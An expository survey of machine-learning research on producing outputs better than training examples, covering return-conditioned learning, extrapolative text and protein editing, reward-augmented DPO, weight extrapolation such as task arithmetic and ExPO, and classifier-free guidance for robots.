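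The researchers tested it on nine datasets from three simulated movement tasks, always requesting the return an expert would earn. On a scale where 100 matches an expert, the average for RvS rose from 64.6 to 76.5, a gain of 18 per cent. The Decision Transformer gained 8 per cent, from 66.7 to 71.9. More than half of the RvS gain came from two datasets from the halfcheetah task, where the unmodified model had done very badly. Its score rose from 16.2 to 42.2 on one and from −0.4 to 40.4 on the other. So the remedy mostly repaired damage that the high request had caused. Earlier results for RvS were better because its developers had tuned the requested return separately for each dataset, which requires testing the model in the environment.

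One could also avoid collapse by never requesting more than the highest recorded return, but this is only a partial solution because the best request for RvS varied by dataset. It was 80 per cent of the maximum on one walker2d dataset and the maximum itself on the other two.

This work includes one claim of real extrapolation. On two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the best return in the data and reported that their modified RvS earned much more than that best return. However, their own table gives reason to doubt that the request was responsible. The modified model had normalised scores of 19.1 on Qbert and 1.4 on Seaquest, while plain imitation, in figures taken from Chen and colleagues, had 17.3 and 2.1. If a model with no requested return does about as well, the improvement over the data probably has another source, or the dataset's best return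 isn't comparable with the test scores. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that they had not achieved the ideal of quality rising with the request, and that it was an open question whether anyone could.

### Why the guarantees stop at the edge of the data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far the return a model earns can fall below the return someone requested. Their theorem has three conditions:

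- **Coverage:** from every starting point, the source policy earns the requested return with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism:** each action has its usual result, except with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency:** after each step, the target falls by exactly the reward just earned.

If a game has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, then a model that has learned the conditional distribution perfectly satisfies

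requested return − average return earned ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Writing a summary can count as a single step, with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose readers give a summary its usual grade 99 per cent of the time, so ε is 0.01. If a tenth of all summaries earn the requested grade, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If one in a thousand does, the limit is about 10, which is ten times the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. If no summary does, α is zero and the formula is undefined.

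A perfectly consistent grader would make ε zero, and this bound would then vanish for any grade that occurs in the data, however rare. But the model still has to learn from a limited number of examples. For a single step, a second bound limits the further loss from imperfect learning to

√(2L) / α

where L is the model's average error, measured as a KL divergence across all the grades in the data. An error of 0.0002 allows a loss of 0.2 when a tenth of summaries earn the requested grade, and a loss of 2 when a hundredth do. The average covers common and rare grades together, so a model can have a small error overall and a large one at the rare grade the user wants.

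Long tasks make high returns even rarer. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a player chooses between two routes. The good route gives 1 point per step and the bad route gives half a point, for as long as the player keeps making the right choice. At each step, the source policy makes the right choice a tenth of the time on the good route and half the time on the bad one. Scoring 3 points takes three right choices in a row on the good route (probability 0.001) or six on the bad route (about 0.016). A model asked for 3 points will therefore choose the bad route about 16 times as often as the good one.

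Only a request for a total that the bad route can't reach would lead the model to the good one. In a game of 20 steps, that means more than 10 points. Such a score is possible, but the source policy earns it less than once in ten billion games, so it would almost certainly be missing from any real dataset. Dynamic programming methods, which estimate the value of each position separately, only need data that includes every individual move.

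### Better totals without an unfamiliar request

One way around this limit is to avoid unfamiliar requests. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, traced part of the difficulty to the consistency condition. Under this condition, if a model starts with a return that some recorded game earned and subtracts each reward it receives, every later target must also match the rest of a recorded game. In a predictable environment, the model can do no better than the best game in the data.

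Their method drops the consistency condition. At each step, it looks up the highest return that any recorded game went on to earn from the current situation and requests that return.

Suppose two recorded games pass through the same position halfway. The first earned 50 points before that position and 30 after it, for a total of 80. The second earned 30 and then 45, for a total of 75. The usual method sets the requested score to 80, follows the first game's opening to earn 50 points, and then lowers the request to the remaining 30. The new method also starts at 80, but at the halfway position it sets the request to 45, because the second game earned that much from there. It finishes with 95, although no recorded game earned more than 80.

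Liu, Yang and colleagues proved that, with exact knowledge of the data's distribution, this policy is at least as good as any policy that keeps the consistency condition. But the policy can still miss the best combination. If the first game had earned only 20 points after halfway, its total would have been 70, so the requested score would have been 75 and the model would have followed the weaker opening. The researchers also showed that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support, which previously required dynamic programming.

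This supervised method can beat its best example while requesting only scores it has already seen from its current situation. But it helps little with a model that writes text one word at a time. Different openings in a game can lead to the same position, but the situation in a summary is all the text so far, so two summaries that begin differently never reach the same one. If the best summary that starts with "Flatmate spent" earned a 7, then 7 is the most the method can request after those words. To use a good ending from a summary that starts another way, the network would have to recognise that the two openings are alike, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

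### Reviews with more stars than the training data

Text experiments give a more encouraging result, at least for a simple quality. In *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) used Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, rated from 1 to 5 stars. They restricted the training reviews to those with 2, 3 or 4 stars, then asked models to rewrite reviews to read like 1-star or 5-star ones.

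Padmakumar and colleagues expected unpredictable results from asking a model directly for a rating it had not seen. They assumed that small improvements to a text are much the same at every rating. Adding "really" to "the food was good" makes it more positive, and so does adding it to "the food was great". A model might learn such edits between 2 and 4 stars and keep applying them past 4.

Their method, Iterative Controlled Extrapolation, works as follows:

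1. A scorer learns to predict the rating of a review from the 2-star to 4-star examples.
2. A language model blanks out parts of each review and fills them in differently, and the scorer rates both versions.
3. The program keeps pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.4 stars. An editing model learns to turn one version into the other, given a tag for "increase" or "decrease".
4. To use the editor, someone gives it a review and a tag, and it edits its own output ten times.

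The scorer can also help during the last step by choosing the best of five candidate edits each time. To judge the results, the researchers trained a separate model on reviews with all five ratings.

They also tested a score-conditioned model, which is close to Steiner's proposal. It learned from the same pairs, but with the new version's numerical rating in place of the tag, and was then asked for a rating that was not in its training data. Outside the training range, the editor with the scorer's help strongly outperformed this model and every other rival. The score-conditioned model did no better than Genhance, the best rival, which changes a review's internal representation instead of its words. The test was difficult for the score-conditioned model, though, because every pair it learned from differed by less than 0.4 stars, and it then had to turn a 3-star review into a 5-star one in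 a single pass.

Hager, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, started from the same idea but found their training pairs by a longer search. Their program also blanks out part of a text and lets a language model fill the gap. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours better scores but sometimes accepts a worse one, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The series of versions is called a Markov chain because each version depends only on the one before. The researchers select useful steps from many chains and train a model to reproduce them. For reviews, the most successful training pairs were the first version in a chain and the best one.

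They demonstrated the principle on strings of 16 zeros and ones, with a maximum score of 314.2. A random search of 10,000 steps got no higher than 244.7. The researchers trained a small network on about 2,000 search steps that had raised the score, then applied it repeatedly, starting from a string of zeros. The fourth application produced a string that scored 314.2. The score depends on a sum with a separate contribution from each position, so the network could learn the better value for each position without seeing a string that had them all right. The invented flatmate example with ten good features works for the same reason.

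The table gives their results for reviews, together with those of Padmakumar and colleagues. It also includes FUDGE, which uses a scorer to guide the model's choice of each word. The middle column shows how often the output reached the requested extreme, according to a judge trained on all five ratings.

| Method | Reached 1 or 5 stars, as requested | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 24% | 1 |
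| Genhance | 39% | 1 |
| Repeated editing, no scorer | 38% | 10 |
| Repeated editing, with scorer | 61% | 10 |
| Random search with scorer | 81% | 496 |
| Model trained on the search | 73% | 1 |

The comparison between the two groups' methods is rough. The groups tested on different samples of reviews, and Hager and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results for repeated editing with the released program. Its developers told them that the results vary a lot between runs.

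### What the scorer contributed

The scorer in both studies was trained only on reviews with 2 to 4 stars, but it was still useful beyond that range. Using it raised the success rate of repeated editing from 38 to 61 per cent, and the random search, which depended on it for every decision, did best.

A likely reason is that the scorer only had to rank candidates. Even if it never predicts a rating much above 4, it can pick the better of two reviews by giving 4.1 to one that deserves 5 stars and 4.0 to one that deserves 4.5. The ranking evidently stayed fairly accurate for some distance outside the training range. FUDGE did much worse with a similar kind of guidance, partly because it has to score a review from its first few words.

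These results support a limited form of Steiner's hypothesis. A model seems able to learn sentiment as a dimension of variation from examples in the middle of the range and extrapolate to the ends. But three features of the task made this extrapolation easier than improving a summary.

Although the star ratings stopped at 4, the language models behind these methods had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which must have included plenty of furious and delighted writing. Hager and colleagues acknowledged this when they explained why they hadn't compared their method with a modern chatbot, which could write a glowing review on request because its training has almost certainly covered that task. Demski described this kind of hidden knowledge in 2021.

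Sentiment is also easy to intensify. A writer can make a restaurant review more positive by adding stronger words, with no new information about the restaurant. Adding stronger words does not make a summary more accurate.

A 5-star review isn't better written than a 3-star one, and optimizing hard for sentiment can make the writing worse. Hager and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how predictable each text was under GPT-2 before and after editing. The random search damaged fluency noticeably more than the model trained on its results. A network similar to the scorer judged sentiment, so some of the successful reviews may contain wording that both networks score incorrectly.

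### Proteins more stable than any in the data

Protein design tests extrapolation on a quality that can't be improved by using stronger adjectives. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a program can treat as a string of letters. The task was to find variants of the human protein ACE2 that are more stable than the natural one. Both groups measured stability by ddG, where lower values mean greater stability. The training data covered ddG values from −4 to 10, and a variant counted as a success if FoldX, a program that estimates a protein's stability, calculated its ddG as −5 or below.

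| Method | Below −5 | Below −6 | Below −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated editing, with scorer | 36.1% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Random search with scorer | 27.0% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Model trained on the search | 74.8% | 61.6% | 46.4% |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence in this area that supervised training can produce outputs better than its examples. Hager and colleagues' model learned from steps taken during the random search. Only about one search in 200 ended below −7, while nearly half of the model's proteins were below it. Running the search ten times as long didn't close the gap. The model seems to have learned which kinds of change help and combined more of them than the search did.

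The training data extended somewhat past the original limit of −4 because the search had already gone beyond it. However, those new proteins had no trustworthy scores, because the search relied on a scorer trained on the original range and the method used FoldX only at the end. The sampling loops, by contrast, are supposed to have a reliable way to identify good outputs in every round.

It also differs from how biologists usually improve proteins. In directed evolution, researchers make many variants, test them in the laboratory, and start the next round from the best ones. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest using their editor to propose candidates between laboratory rounds. That would be a sensible precaution, since FoldX only estimates stability and a protein that scores well may be less stable than predicted.

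All of these methods either ask for "more" or "less" or learn to make improvements. The successful ones break a large improvement into steps that resemble the training data, or learn from a search that has already taken those steps. None of them goes directly from a requested score above the training range to an output.

### Is a rare top score an extrapolation?

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest that work on modern chatbots has come to Steiner's proposal. It combines score-conditioning with DPO, using UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10.

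If one response scored 9 and another 8, ordinary DPO makes the second less likely, even though it is nearly as good. Zhang and colleagues turned each pair into two training examples, so that the response that scored 9 is preferred when the prompt asks for a 9, and the other is preferred when it asks for an 8. After training, the user always asks for a 10.

The researchers describe this as helping the model "extrapolate to more optimal regions". They suggest that learning what distinguishes an 8 from a 9 makes it easier for a model to produce a 10. To test whether the number mattered, they varied the request given to a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2. The table shows how often a judge preferred its responses to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, after correcting for length.

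| Training | Score requested | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | 21.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 24.4% |
| DPO with scores | 6 | 25.6% |
| DPO with scores | 8 | 28.7% |
| DPO with scores | 10 | 31.2% |

Quality rose with the requested score, which is the goal of score-conditioning. Some of the benefit did not depend on requesting a high score, because the model trained with scores beat ordinary DPO even when asked for a 6. Part of it also came from the wording of the prompt, which explains that 10 is the highest score. That wording improved the ordinary DPO model by 3 points, though that model had never trained on scores. A language model has already learned something about what "10 out of 10" means, so the number is not just an arbitrary position on a scale.

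But a 10 is within the training range. Responses with that score are rare in the data, which makes the request difficult in the way Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bounds describe, with an α that is small but not zero. A stricter test would be to remove every response scoring above 7 from the training data, ask for a 10, and have GPT-4 grade the results on the original scale. The win rates in the table compare the model with another model, so they don't measure whether its responses would earn a 10, a 9 or an 8.

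Zhang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also depends on coverage. They proved that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The gap is multiplied by a term that depends on how well the data constrain the reward of the responses the best model would write. If those responses differ in important ways from everything in the data, the term can be so large that no realistic amount of data would make the guarantee useful.

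The method beat ordinary DPO on this test for all five models trained. Some models also gave longer responses. One model's average length rose from 1,544 to 2,543 characters, and its win rate rose by 26 points before correcting for length and 8 points after. Qwen2's responses hardly changed in length.

### How the error grows with the target

A theory of extrapolation must assume something about what happens where there are no data. In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) made a simple assumption and worked out its consequences for diffusion models, which generate an image or other object by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

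The method starts with a small set of examples with noisy scores and a much larger set without scores. A reward model learns from the small set and predicts scores for the large one. The diffusion model then trains on all of these examples with the score as an input, and a user requests a target value *a*.

The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that realistic examples lie in a limited region of all possible ones, as natural proteins do among all strings of amino acids, and that leaving this region lowers the reward. Yuan and colleagues model the region as a flat subspace, which has fewer dimensions than the space around it. The second assumption is that true quality is linear within the subspace, so a step in the right direction adds the same amount of quality wherever one starts.

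They then bound the gap between the target and the average reward of the generated samples by a sum of three errors:

- The reward model may be wrong about the kind of sample that the target calls for.
- The diffusion model may fail to match the requested distribution within the subspace.
- Some samples may fall outside the subspace and lose reward.

The error from the reward model grows with the target. A case with a single feature shows why. Suppose each unit of the feature adds 1 point of quality, but the reward model has estimated 1.1 points from noisy grades. To reach a target of *a*, the generator produces a sample with *a*/1.1 units of the feature, so the true quality is *a*/1.1 and the shortfall is

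a − a/1.1 ≈ 0.09a

A request for a score of 2 falls short by about 0.18, and a request for 10 by about 0.91, because the same error in the slope has a larger effect at higher requested scores. More graded examples would improve the slope estimate, but the error would still grow with the requested score.

Even so, this failure is mild, because quality keeps rising with the requested score but falls short of the request. In the linear case, quality can collapse only because of the other errors. A target far above the training scores pushes the generator towards samples unlike its training data, and these may be unrealistic. Yuan and colleagues describe choosing the target as a trade-off, because a higher target pushes harder towards reward but also moves samples further from the data.

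They extended parts of the analysis to neural networks, which can represent curved relationships, but the simple behaviour at distant targets comes from the straight line. Sentiment may be close to linear from 1 to 5 stars, which would explain why models could extrapolate past 4. Summary quality probably isn't linear. Mentioning the concert tickets improves the flatmate summary, and so does including the question about the lease. A model trained on summaries with one, two or three such details could learn that more details earn a higher grade. At some point, though, another detail makes the summary too long to be useful, and the model can't learn where that point is from grades that stop at 7.

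## Extending the difference between an ordinary model and a better one

A user who asks for an output with a score of 8 relies on the network to continue a pattern beyond the scores it has seen. In his later post on superhuman ethics, Steiner described another way to get outputs better than the training examples, one that needs no scores. A developer would fine-tune GPT-3 on expert answers, measure how the model had changed, and then change it further in the same direction.

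In Steiner's example, thoughtful people write careful answers to moral dilemmas, and GPT-3 is fine-tuned to imitate them. If GPT-3 already represented "degree of ethical expertise" as one of the main ways texts differ, fine-tuning might mostly move the model along that dimension, and applying the same change again could move it past the people who wrote the answers. Steiner compared this to arithmetic on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. Subtracting "London" from "UK" and adding "Paris" gives roughly "France".

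### Unwanted differences and missing skills

Steiner raised two objections to his own proposal. One was that expert answers differ from ordinary web text in much more than expertise. They may also be longer, more formal and about a narrower range of subjects. Extending the change would extend all of these differences, and might produce a model that lectures people at length. He wrote that isolating expertise would require generating a whole parallel internet full of highly ethical people and collecting text from it the way OpenAI had collected the original text.

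He suggested a cheaper remedy, in which GPT-3 would generate the answers and a classifier trained on expert answers would reject enough of the bad ones to raise the average. Both sets of text would then come from GPT-3 and differ mainly in what the classifier measures.

His other objection concerned skills that the model lacks. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic mainly because it had never learned the necessary steps, and only secondarily, if at all, because it was imitating people who are bad at arithmetic. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 without carrying the 1 and answers 32. Fine-tuning on expert sums teaches it to carry, and it answers 42. Applying the same change again can't improve on a correct answer, and the model might "carry the 1 twice" and answer 52.

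Steiner thought ethics was more promising than arithmetic because a model of human text also learns how people judge decisions afterwards, and those judgments are often wiser than the decisions themselves. But he expected the same failure when a model gave bad ethical answers because it lacked a skill.

### Adding and subtracting weights

A model's weights are its parameters. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that simple sums on these numbers can change a model's behaviour in predictable ways. They define a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

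τ = θ_after − θ_before

One can add any multiple of this vector to a model of the same design:

θ_new = θ + λτ

When θ is the original model, a λ of 1 gives the fine-tuned model and a λ of 0 leaves the original unchanged. Steiner's proposal corresponds to a λ above 1. A negative λ moves the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

The closest experiment to Steiner's proposal used a negative λ. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on highly toxic online comments, after which a classifier rated 57 per cent of its output as toxic. They then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The new model lies further along the straight line from the toxic model through the original one, so it extends the difference between a bad model and a better one.

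The method cut toxic output from 4.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-2 to 0.8 per cent, while fine-tuning on non-toxic comments cut it only to 1.8 per cent. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction mattered. As with the restaurant reviews, though, the model only had to strengthen a simple quality it already knew, in this case politeness.

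The researchers chose λ by testing different values on held-out data. Their other experiments added vectors for different tasks to make one model good at several of them. They didn't set out to improve a model at a single task by extending its own task vector.

### Going further than preference training went

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, did try this. Their method, ExPO, takes a model θ₁ that has gone through preference training, such as DPO or RLHF, and the supervised model θ₀ from which that training started. The new weights are

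θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

If training raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and α is 0.5, ExPO sets it to 0.65. It adjusts every weight this way, without further training.

Zheng and colleagues got the idea from averaging the weights of the two models, which usually produced a model with a reward between those of the original two. They reasoned that θ₁ might be an average of θ₀ and some better model, which they could find by extending the line from θ₀ through θ₁.

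A standard approximation from calculus shows when this should help. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ satisfies people. For a small enough step,

Ω(θ₂) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α · ∇Ω(θ₁) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

where the gradient ∇Ω(θ₁) gives the direction in which Ω rises fastest. The new model is better if quality was still rising along the line when training stopped. This is likely, because the KL penalty in preference training deliberately keeps the model near its starting point. ExPO may therefore succeed partly by undoing some of that caution.

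The researchers applied ExPO to twelve openly available models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tried values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the one that produced the highest average response score from a reward model not used in training. Seven of the twelve did best at 0.5, the highest value tried, and might have improved further at higher values.

Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose for all twelve models, by an average of 4.4 percentage points before correcting for answer length and 2.1 points after. The corrected gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.66.

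In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues used DPO to train four models from the same starting point on 5 to 40 per cent of the UltraFeedback data. They compared these with a publicly available model trained on the full dataset. The win rates in the table are corrected for length.

| Share of the data used | Best α | Win rate before ExPO | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 9.1% | 14.7% |
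| 10% | 8 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The less data a model had trained on, the further the researchers could extend its change before the reward began to fall. The model trained on 5 per cent of the data did best when moved 26 times as far as training had moved it. The model trained on 20 per cent, once extended, beat the one trained on all the data. The search for α used 1,000 extra prompts, but training on those prompts and their preference labels instead raised the reward much less.

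These results are better evidence about extrapolation than about supervised learning on expert answers, because θ₁ came from preference training in every successful case. The tests also compare each new model with the one it came from, so they show that extrapolation produced a better model, but not that the new model's responses beat the best ones in the training data.

### What else the change contains

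Length is the clearest unwanted difference that ExPO extends. In UltraFeedback, the preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so preference training teaches a model to write longer responses as well as better ones. For the model trained on 40 per cent of the data, even a small α made the responses much longer without a lasting rise in reward. Raising the learning rate or training for more rounds had a similar effect, giving a better model before extrapolation but a worse one after, probably because the extra training taught the model more accidental features such as length.

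Zheng and colleagues also ran something close to Steiner's original experiment. They extended the difference between a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. This made the model worse. They suggested that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't naturally move a model toward what people prefer. Steiner's objection offers a more specific explanation, that instruction data differ from web text in format, subject and style as well as quality. Preference data avoid much of this because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The result matches Steiner's prediction, though one pair of models isn't enough to confirm his explanation.

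Extrapolation can also weaken other abilities. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that, after training against a judge, lost much of its ability to answer questions by quoting from a passage. Extending the weights past the judge-trained version increased that loss by 36 per cent on average over four tests. On the English test, the score fell 38 points with training and about 23 more with extrapolation. Averaging the weights with those of the parent model recovered 41 per cent of the loss on average. The judge evidently didn't reward this ability, so nothing preserved it as the weights moved further from the parent model's.

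Extending the difference sometimes trades one kind of failure for another. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extended the line between programming models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers of different strictness. Over a wide range, the resulting models solved about the same number of problems, but in one direction fewer programs exceeded the limits on computing resources and more gave wrong answers. A developer who measured only efficiency would have thought the models were improving. Further out, the output collapsed.

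Researchers have tried several ways to separate the wanted change from the rest, and Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction. They wanted a model to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews using sentiment labels only for Amazon reviews. They took the task vector for Amazon sentiment, added the vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracted the one for predicting Amazon text. With the smallest of three models, accuracy on Yelp rose from 88.6 to 89.9 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for training on labelled Yelp reviews. The same method could in principle remove the difference in style between expert answers and web text, but it would require expert-style text without the expertise.

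*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of extending a change in a model that generates test scenarios. One version of the model favours realistic scenarios and the other favours difficult ones. Extending the line from the realistic version through the difficult one quickly made the model unstable, while adding multiples of a learned preference vector was much steadier. If both versions started from the same weights, the reason is easy to see. With τ_R and τ_D for their task vectors, going half as far again past the difficult version adds

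1.5 τ_D − 0.5 τ_R

to the starting weights. The formula therefore removes training in realism as it adds training in difficulty.

A third approach extends only part of the change. The change to each block of weights is a table of numbers, which one can break down into simple patterns ranked by size. *LoX* (2025) extends only the largest patterns, to make a model's safety training harder to undo. With α at 1.25, this preserved more of the model's usefulness than extending the whole change, as ExPO does. The smaller patterns presumably contain more of the accidental changes.

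All three remedies depend on different skills occupying different directions in the weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls this property weight disentanglement and identifies it as necessary for task arithmetic. Without it, no choice of α can improve one behaviour and leave the others unchanged.

### Does extrapolation improve arithmetic?

Steiner didn't expect extrapolation to help with mathematics, and the evidence on this is mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested their twelve models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Six got better with ExPO and six got worse. The largest changes were:

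| Model | Before ExPO | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 11.4% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 67.3% | 59.6% |

The Zephyr models probably didn't learn arithmetic from ExPO. Their extrapolation factor α was 0.3 or less, and they had trained on general preferences. More likely, they could already solve many of these problems and ExPO made them do so more often. The Llama model already got two thirds of the problems right, and ExPO hurt its performance.

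Training on mathematics itself gives a better test. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. It takes the weights at two points in training, t₀ and t₁, and predicts those at a later time t′ by continuing the line:

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β · (W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where β = (t′ − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

Here β is the distance along the line and is unrelated to the KL penalty. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, scores rose with moderate extrapolation and fell with further extrapolation. When the line ran from the start of training to step 300, scores peaked at a predicted step of about 900, or three times the measured change.

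So extending a change can improve a model's mathematics, which Steiner doubted. But reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already manages to write, so much of the measured change may be the model doing more often what it could already do. Steiner's objection was about steps that the model never takes on its own, which fine-tuning on expert sums can teach. Neither experiment shows extrapolation giving a model a skill it lacked.

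The study explains the decline differently from either of Steiner's objections. Two points in training give only an imperfect estimate of the line's direction, and extending the line three times as far makes the error three times as large. Even an estimate with no unwanted content on average would go wrong if the line were extended far enough. Yuan and colleagues' theory of score-conditioning predicted the same kind of growing error.

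### Extending the difference between two predictions

Extrapolation can also work on a model's predictions. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, compares what a model would produce with a condition and without one, then exaggerates the difference. In the flatmate example, the condition is a grade of 7. The guided log-probability of a summary is

log p_w(y | x, s) = log p(y | x) + w · [log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)] + constant

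The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model imitates people and ignores the grade when w is 0, and it is the ordinary score-conditioned model when w is 1. A w above 1 extrapolates beyond that model, as ExPO extrapolates beyond θ₁, with w corresponding to 1 + α.

To see what w does, remove the logarithms:

p_w(y | x, s) ∝ p(y | x) · [p(y | x, s) / p(y | x)]^w

By Bayes' rule, as before, the ratio in brackets is p(s | x, y) divided by a number that is the same for every summary of the post, so

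p_w(y | x, s) ∝ p(y | x) · p(s | x, y)^w

Guidance therefore raises the chance of earning the grade to the power w. In the RLHF formula, this is equivalent to using the logarithm of that chance as the reward and setting the KL penalty coefficient β to 1/w. The user still asks for a 7, which occurs in the data, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate to a grade absent from the data, such as an 8.

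The table applies the formula to the three kinds of summary from before.

| Summary | Source policy | Chance of a 7 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Adequate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Sharp | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Overall chance of a 7 | 0.26 | | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

At w = 2, the sharp summary's weight is 0.10 × 0.80² = 0.064, which is divided by the total of 0.118 for all three kinds. As w grows, the overall chance of a 7 approaches but can't exceed 0.80, the chance for the best kind of summary that people write. Plain conditioning leaves common but mediocre summaries in place. Exact guidance fixes this, but it still cannot produce a summary that the source policy never would.

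A real network only estimates the two probabilities, and guidance magnifies its mistakes. Suppose people write a certain garbled summary once in 100,000 times, but the network, when asked for a 7, wrongly gives it a probability of one in 5,000. The ratio in brackets is then 20, although with exact probabilities it could never exceed 1/0.26, or about 4. At w = 1, the mistake hardly matters, because the garbled summary appears only once in 5,000 attempts. At w = 2, it appears about once in 500. At w = 5, the factor is 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and the garbled summary makes up about half of the output.

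### Guidance on simulated robots

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) connected guidance to reinforcement learning in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the policy earns on average from the same situation. They proved that multiplying each action's probability by a factor never makes a policy worse, provided the factor is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. Raising such a factor to a positive power keeps both properties, so in theory no positive exponent w makes the policy worse. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

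Their networks generate actions the way diffusion models generate images. The program hides the condition in a tenth of the training examples, so a single network learns to act both with and without it. At each step of generation, the program computes both predictions and extends the difference between them by w. A user can try different values of w without retraining.

In the simplest experiments, the condition was a goal, such as a place in a maze, and the network learned from recorded movements that had reached it. The researchers compared w = 3 with w = 1 on 24 simulated tasks. Guidance improved the success rate on 17 tasks, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on three. The average success rate rose from about 17 to 22 per cent. The table shows some of the extremes.

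| Task | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Handling one cube, seen through a camera | 13% | 37% |
| Moving a point through a maze with teleporters | 46% | 41% |
| Solving a 4 × 4 puzzle | 0% | 0% |

The puzzle fits Steiner's objection about missing skills. The conditioned model never solved it, and exaggerating the condition's effect through guidance didn't help. In the other tasks, the model already succeeded sometimes, and guidance made it succeed more often.

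In tests, success generally rose with w but sometimes fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think the policy had probably moved too far from the data. At high w, using one network for both predictions worked better than training two, which they attribute to shared internal representations. Another possible reason is that a single network probably makes similar errors with and without the condition, and these would partly cancel in the subtraction.

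In a second set of experiments, a separate network estimated advantages, and the condition was whether an action's advantage was at least zero. In theory, w should then make no difference, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. In practice, varying w still improved performance. Some of the benefit of guidance may therefore come from correcting a network that hasn't fully separated good actions from bad ones.

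### A robot that learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used the same kind of conditioning on real machines. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and controls two robot arms. The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Their method runs in a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task, people record whether it succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct it.
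2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. An action counts as good if it brought success sufficiently closer than that network had predicted. The program labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
4. The robot's model trains on all the actions with these labels as an input. In later attempts, it always receives the positive label.

The researchers compared the final model with a version fine-tuned only on human demonstrations of each task. The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour at making espresso and handling varied laundry, and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on everything except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, a T-shirt had to end up with its collar facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

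Advantage conditioning also did much better than PPO on the same data. That comparison favours methods that can learn from old recordings, because PPO normally needs fresh attempts after every few updates, and those attempts are expensive to collect with real robots.

These are strong results for training on scored examples but not for extrapolation, because Amin and colleagues ran the robot with w at 1 by default. The improvement came from conditioning on good actions and from new attempts that extended the data, as in the sampling loops for text. They found that raising w to between 1.5 and 2.5 helped in some cases, but high values could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

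Steiner's objections don't explain those movements very well. The robot already had the skills, and the positive and negative examples came largely from the same tasks and machines. The researchers did label every human correction as positive, which could teach the model to associate the label with a human style of movement. But they attribute the movements to high guidance, which pushes actions to the edge of what the model has learned. There, as with the garbled summary, a small error in either prediction can have a large effect.

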